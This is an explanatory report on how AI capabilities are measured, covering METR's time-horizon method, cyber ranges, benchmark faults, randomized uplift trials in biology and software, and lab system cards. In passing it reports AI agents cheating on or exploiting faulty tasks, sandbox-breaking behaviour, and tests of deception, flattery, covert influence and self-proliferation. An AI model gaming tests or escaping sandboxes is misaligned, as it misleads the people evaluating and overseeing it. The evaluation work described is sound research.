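Contamination will still return. By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, and Epoch lists the solutions, some with links to the full proofs. Epoch had not by then tested any model with training data recent enough to include these solutions, but later models will have such data.

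## Agent task suites calibrated on human experts

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reports AI models' results in terms of the time a person would need for the same work. This is easier to understand than a benchmark score of 80%, which means little to somebody who has never seen the questions. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. METR's funding comes mainly from philanthropies, and the labs also give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

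METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The name misleads people into thinking that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30 takes eight hours.

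METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

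Each model attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act step by step. METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail, and set the pass mark at human performance for tasks with graded scores. It gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that the family would not dominate the result.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

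P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half. The formula closely resembles the Rasch model that NIST's statisticians used for GPQA-Diamond, except that it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

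Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope *b* of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds.

METR publishes 80% time horizons but not 99% ones. It would need many more very short tasks to measure those, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

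Other curves are possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work a task contains. If so, the example model's chance of success would halve with each additional two hours. It would succeed on only 6% of eight-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes instead of 24. Two analysts who agree on the 50% horizon could therefore give a client quite different advice about longer tasks or higher success rates.

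### The estimates so far

In the original study, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between any two models' horizons hardly changes.

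*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human data, allowing for uncertain human times and failed attempts. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR (2026) revised the task suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The revised suite has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The table combines estimates from that release with one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) quotes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

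| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

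In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

The new suite gave the same doubling time as the old one for 2019 onwards, about 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one. Most of the models were the same, so the change came largely from the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and admits that it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. A drop of a fifth in the measured doubling time can therefore depend on which tasks passed a quality check.

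Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do most half-hour ones, but going from half an hour to five hours, also a factor of ten, is much harder.

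Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 occurred on the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability adds many minutes.

### When models outlast the tasks

To find where a curve crosses 50%, a tester needs tasks on both sides of the crossing. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate.

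Suppose a model solves 70% of the 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. The horizon is then longer than 16 hours, and estimating it means extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The estimate is 29 hours if the slope is 1 and 69 hours if it is 0.4. The data that determine the slope come mostly from short tasks, which are weak evidence of performance on 50-hour tasks.

This has strange effects, as an analysis by METR (2026) shows. When the analyst treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although this hypothetical model was strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

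A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few of the public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since the model is generally good at optimisation problems.

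The human times are least reliable for long tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and it believes 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks that look longest will tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. However, ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

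METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the larger suite was nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In response to the excitement that followed, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite was still far from saturated at 80% or 95% success.

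Moving to the 80% horizon helps less than it seems. METR found that reasonable alternative curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon, while *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are far too high, because the hard tasks of any given length lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. An assurance report should not depend on this number when two careful reanalyses correct it in opposite directions.

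METR's remedy was to build longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

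### The experts and their hours

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR based its human times on a small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, and most of its members attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if they work faster than other people, tasks would look shorter, which would lower the models' horizons. The trend could be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones and the doubling time would be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for more.

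The experts' familiarity with the job matters more than their skill. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. At a ratio of 5 to 18, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for someone who already knew the project.

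### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Hardly any carry a severe penalty for mistakes, and none involve working with other people. Witkin calls many of them contrived and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about the trend, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged agents' work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR has separately studied AI's effect on people's productivity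 in a trial with developers.

A better check became available this autumn, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete its researchers' actual tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that METR's benchmark, and especially the forecasts others have built on it, badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

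Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's percentages, with a slope of 0.6 that fits them tolerably well, gives a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and about two and a half hours in October. The October figure is about a fifth of what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February. That gap is roughly what one would expect from METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, if OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need.

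The growth rate fits Naam's criticism less well. An increase from 40 minutes to two and a half hours in seven months is a doubling about every 110 days, which lies between METR's doubling times for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2023 (131 days). Naam's point about slower growth concerns 80% success between June and October, which is a higher standard over a shorter period. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness that METR's do not, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose differently as the agents improve. Still, the benchmark seems to track the pace of growth about right but overstate the level for work inside an organisation.

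### Extrapolation

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. They warned that the calculation left out most of the uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

The projected date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 12 hours, starting with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would take until early 2028 at one doubling every 196 days, but only until January 2027 at one every 89 days. METR has defended its exponential curve on the grounds that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted the models up to March 2025 much worse, but a curve that fits past data well can still be wrong about next year. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also finds that several plausible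 growth curves can't be told apart using the data.

Informed people have so far underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was far too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the gain, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand as fast.

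### UK AISI's tasks and cyber ranges

UK AISI also rates tasks by the time an expert would need, with a focus on cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 the institute shortened this estimate to under five months. METR estimates a doubling time of between six and seven months for the whole period since 2019, and a little over four months for models since 2023. Both organisations found rapid exponential growth and later shortened their estimates of the doubling time.

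The two teams' results agree closely, though they used different tasks. Both teams measure difficulty by human time, so any flaw in that method would affect both sets of results. They also now share software, since METR moved its suite to UK AISI's Inspect in January. To check the effect of the move, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with METR's own system, apparently because its scaffold suited them better. The differences on the new tasks were very small.

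UK AISI's cyber ranges are a harder test. A range is a simulated computer network that an agent must break into and move through, with each step depending on the ones before it. On one range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, UK AISI found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 under the same token limit. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail task. But the steps are not equally hard, and an undefended simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones.

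### Faulty tasks and unreliable agents

An agent's score can be wrong because the test is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined widely used agent tests and found serious faults. SWE-bench Verified had too few software tests to catch some incorrect fixes. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some customers ask for things the rules forbid. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty response passes. Such faults can make a score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. The paper offers a checklist that covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to measure and whether the scoring recognises success.

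METR made similar repairs to its suite in the January revision. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, about a third in all, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. METR now uses keyword searches and AI reviewers to look for cheating in every evaluation, and several people check the suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

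A single success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently on the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A company could safely give the agent the first group if it knew which tasks they were. The mixed group is more dangerous, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

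Rabanser and colleagues (2026), mostly at Princeton, try to measure reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They test whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes to the instructions, can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the damage when it fails. Across 14 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Marcus is therefore right to complain that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent's work is dependable. Using an 80% horizon would not fully address his complaint, because an agent that fails one time in five but reports its failures may be more useful than one that fails one time in ten but claims to have succeeded.

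### Tests without a pass mark

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, which does not run out of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost them about $2,500 in labour. Six models, with up to $10,000 each per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

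The score measures the amount of improvement, so it isn't capped by a hardest task, although the contest may run out of possible improvements. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The agents also started from a program that experts had been refining for almost two years, so easy gains were scarce.

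Kapoor and colleagues (2026) move further from the benchmark format with what they call open-world evaluations. Testers give an agent one long real-world task, observe its work and read the records closely. In the first case, the agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involved accounts, forms and a review process outside the testers' control. It succeeded with very little human help.

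One success of this kind is a useful early warning that something is possible, but it does not provide a success rate or a confidence interval. The testers may also have to step in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a login page, and each time they must decide whether that counts as a failure. Such tests are also hard to repeat, since Apple can change its review process before the next model is ready. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, who called METR's turn towards more open-ended tasks a welcome change, told MIT Technology Review that much more work is needed.

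## Controlled trials with people

Human uplift studies measure how an AI system affects people's performance, which it doesn't always improve despite the name. Most are randomized controlled trials, the kind that medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the AI and compare how well they do. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ in talent, experience and motivation only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

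A benchmark can't show how much an AI system helps somebody, because nobody uses the system during the test. The nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. In a study by Scale AI's research division, biology novices who used models scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored alone. Some of that gap may exist because the novices had older models.

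The Virology Capabilities Test is also a written test, so only a laboratory trial can show whether novices can do the work.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and researchers want to know whether an AI system raises this to 20%. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is approximately

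n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure the variation between individual results. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 people per group and 392 in all.

Few trials are that large. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies with people who had worked on them. The median study had 110 participants, or 55 per group if there were two groups. The table shows what a trial of that size could detect.

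| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group | Power with 55 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 | 77% |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 | 32% |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 | 17% |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 | 12% |

A trial of median size would therefore miss a doubling from 10% to 20% about two times in three. Trials that record a score or a number of hours, instead of success or failure, can use fewer people because each result carries more information.

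Safety claims often need the opposite conclusion, that a model gives no meaningful help, and this also takes large groups. Suppose 10% of people succeed with or without the model, and a lab wants to show that the uplift is below 5 percentage points. It would need about 445 people per group for an 80% chance of doing so, even with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Reporting "no significant uplift" is easier, because a smaller trial is more likely to miss a real effect. Regulators should ask for the confidence interval and for the largest uplift the lab considered acceptable before the trial began.

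### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

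The staff gave participants no technical help. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from, but participants knew whether they had access to AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from the AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

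The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its designers had expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a one-sided test 90% power. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. By the same calculation, those rates would have required about 115 people per group. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

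Adding participants would have required a lot more laboratory time. Each person was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, so 153 people account for almost 24,000 hours, not counting staff time. A trial with 200 people per group would take more than 62,000 hours.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, an approach similar to UK AISI's method for benchmarks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval gives policymakers, who previously had almost no data, a useful rough upper limit. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the estimate for a "typical" task is based on five tasks in one laboratory.

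They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people attempted every step, and a person who never starts a task also fails all its later steps. In the more careful version of this analysis, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

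The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that AI improved performance on this task is a little too strong, because the P value was 0.059 in a one-sided test and would be roughly double that in a two-sided one. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but attendance came after random assignment, so the groups in this comparison may differ in more than their access to AI. Because the study compared several tasks, one significant result could also be due to chance.

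### Hands or bad advice?

The novices may have failed because laboratory work requires skills that no text can teach, or because the models gave them bad advice. The difference matters for forecasting, since better models would fix only the second problem.

Some of the trial's data suggest that manual skill mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show careful technique. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

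In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found more evidence of bad advice. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing suitable materials before starting the hands-on part. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

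The higher figure is a best case, because participants who got a workable plan from the models may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, the reanalysis shows that the models failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where they should be strongest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

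The age of the result is therefore a serious problem. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, when labs were already selling newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. A lab or government that cites the trial in December 2026 as evidence that current models are safe would be relying on results from models more than a year out of date.

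### Developers who thought they were faster

A trial needs far fewer people if each of them works under both conditions. METR used this design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) to test whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. The team recruited 16 developers, who listed jobs that needed doing on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that job, and the developers reported how long they had spent on it.

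The measure was simply

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for some jobs being harder than others. Because every developer did jobs of both kinds, differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. It is the same idea as pairing questions when comparing two models. Listing the jobs beforehand also prevents a problem in studies that count lines of code or completed jobs, where AI can raise the count by writing longer code or splitting up the work.

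Allowing developers to use AI made their work take 19% longer across 246 tasks (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists had forecast savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Surveying users or experts instead of running the trial would have wrongly suggested that AI saved time.

Since the developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own times, their expectations could have influenced the result. But they believed AI was saving them time, so such a bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. The researchers also analysed 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings, about 29% of the total working time.

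It is less certain how far the finding extends, because the sample was narrow. It had sixteen people, some of them from METR's professional networks. They knew their projects extremely well, and only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor that served as the main AI tool, before the study. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They caution that many of these are specific to the setting, and that AI could still help elsewhere.

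### When people refuse the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (including ten from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they point towards a speedup. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

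The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Holding back jobs from a trial can bias its estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer leaves out two of the four jobs where AI helps, the trial measures 12.5%. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate for the eight remaining jobs, but not for all ten. Adding more jobs selected in the same way would make the estimate more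 precise without correcting the bias.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower limits, and calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. That is a fair reading, but another problem it lists could make the speedup look larger than it was: some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. If the AI-assisted code was worse, part of any time saved would come from doing less work.

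METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, all of which have drawbacks. Fixed tasks stop people from withholding the ones they like to do with AI, but give up the realism that made the first trial persuasive. Assigning each developer to one condition reduces selective choice of tasks, but again requires many developers and may drive away even more people who depend on AI.

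### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Six of the 16 studies discussed were about biology. Two of the researchers also worked on the Active Site trial, so the practitioners' experience overlaps somewhat with the published evidence. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, though the team tried repeatedly to reach more.

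The interviews identified nine challenges. Four are familiar from other fields: measuring only some of the routes to an outcome, recruiting the right people, documenting the work, and interpreting results later. Four more have precedents, but the usual remedies are no longer enough. These concern the comparison group, differences in people's skill with AI, leakage of AI into the control group, and expectations about what AI can do.

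The ninth challenge, which is new, is that a company can change its model at any time without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests. In the Active Site trial, GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left. Everyone in the AI group got it at once, so the comparison between groups remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models instead of one product.

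Choosing a comparison group is also hard when ordinary search engines include AI. Active Site blocked AI summaries in search results, which allows a clear comparison with conditions before chatbots. A regulator deciding whether to allow one more model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have. But comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a gradual increase in risk, which one practitioner likened to boiling a frog. If each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points to novices' success rate, no single increase may seem alarming, but together they add 15.

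Misuse studies are also limited because researchers can't recruit terrorists and have to use students or professionals with different motives. The studies usually test only one route to a harmful outcome, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

The practitioners suggest shared libraries of tasks, fixed versions of models for the length of a study, and clearer conventions for comparison groups. They also propose a period after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. One pointed out that companies often release products in stages, which would allow cheap experiments if they worked with academics to decide who gets access first. These experiments could produce large samples for studies of productivity, but they would be of little use for studying weapons, because nobody wants the real outcome to happen.

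The nine challenges do not include sample size. Paskov and colleagues left out statistical validity as a category because the practitioners had difficulty defining and generalizing effects, not estimating them. Yet the median sample of 110 participants severely limits what a trial can detect when the outcome is rare, as the Active Site trial showed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes statistical validity in its four-part framework and adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

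Official guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST is taking comments on its draft about uplift, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. By then, the interviews behind the RAND-led study will be about a year and a half old.

### What labs and independent teams disclose

Readers need to know at least who took part in a trial, what the comparison group had, and when the researchers had planned to stop. If researchers check their results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find a significant difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A lab hoping for a reassuring result could instead stop before there is enough data to show a significant difference.

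The Active Site paper answers all three questions. It describes the participants' education and experience, lists what each group could use, and gives a fixed end date. Its researchers registered the design before participants started and assigned everyone to groups in a single batch. They also disclose changes that a sceptic would want to know about. For example, after the trial ended, but before they learned who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value. METR has published the data from both of its developer trials, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

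AI labs tend to publish much less about their own trials. Paskov and colleagues name Anthropic as an example of a developer whose published results omit important details of method because of safety concerns. One practitioner said it is often impossible to tell from a lab's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Without knowing how long people worked, readers can't check whether the trial ended on schedule. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies were rare, and they were either short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues count one by Anthropic among them.

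Safety is a good reason to withhold the details of a dangerous task, but not the number of participants, the length of the trial or what the comparison group was allowed to use, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon. Active Site published all three for a study of virus production.

That trial was not entirely independent of the labs, either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading labs founded, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Labs can therefore help pay for a trial whose methods outsiders can examine, but only if the trial is published. The people behind three of the 16 studies in the RAND-led interviews did not expect to publish them, for proprietary or security reasons.

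## What the labs measure and report about their own models

When a frontier lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and their results. On release day, readers have little other evidence about the model. The cards are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and deception before it reaches the most dangerous capabilities on page 71.

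### What only a lab can measure

Some of this evidence could only have come from the labs. To predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Outside evaluators, who don't have such records, have to invent tasks that resemble real work. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But people at an AI company aren't typical customers, so the result may not hold for everyone else.

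Labs can also make a version of a model for a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic ran it on a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not lower the score. An outsider with only the commercial product could not have run the test this way.

A lab can use its model's weights to study what happens inside the model, and its training records to check whether a test resembles something the model has practised. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists monitoring during training, internal transcripts and interpretability research among Anthropic's sources of evidence. Labs also have the resources for thousands of long runs, and employ people who know which settings make a model perform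 best. Government testers rely on that knowledge too. When CAISI (2026), as the US centre was then called, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the settings the developer recommended.

### Tools that outsiders have reused

The labs have published some of their testing tools. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates tests that safety researchers used to run by hand. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model then plays the user and makes up the files and tools that the tested model sees, and another reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. UK AISI used an early version in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, writes its own scenarios and estimates how often the behaviour occurs. It is better than Petri for measuring a suspected problem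 but less suited to finding unexpected ones.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as writing legal briefs and making spreadsheets. Professionals compare the results with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the testing company Artificial Analysis now runs models from many developers on them. The follow-up, GDPval v2, is an internal test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Outsiders can therefore rerun part of the first version but must rely on OpenAI's reported results for the second.

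Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability tests in 2024, covering persuasion, hacking, self-proliferation (whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources) and a model's reasoning about itself. UK AISI's public collection of tests for Inspect includes versions of some of these tests. The US centre tested DeepSeek's model with FrontierScience, OpenAI's science benchmark.

When an outsider runs a lab's tool, the lab no longer controls which results get published, but it has still decided what the tool tests for. If the tool uses one of the lab's own models as the judge, that model's blind spots also affect the results.

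### From a test to a release at Anthropic

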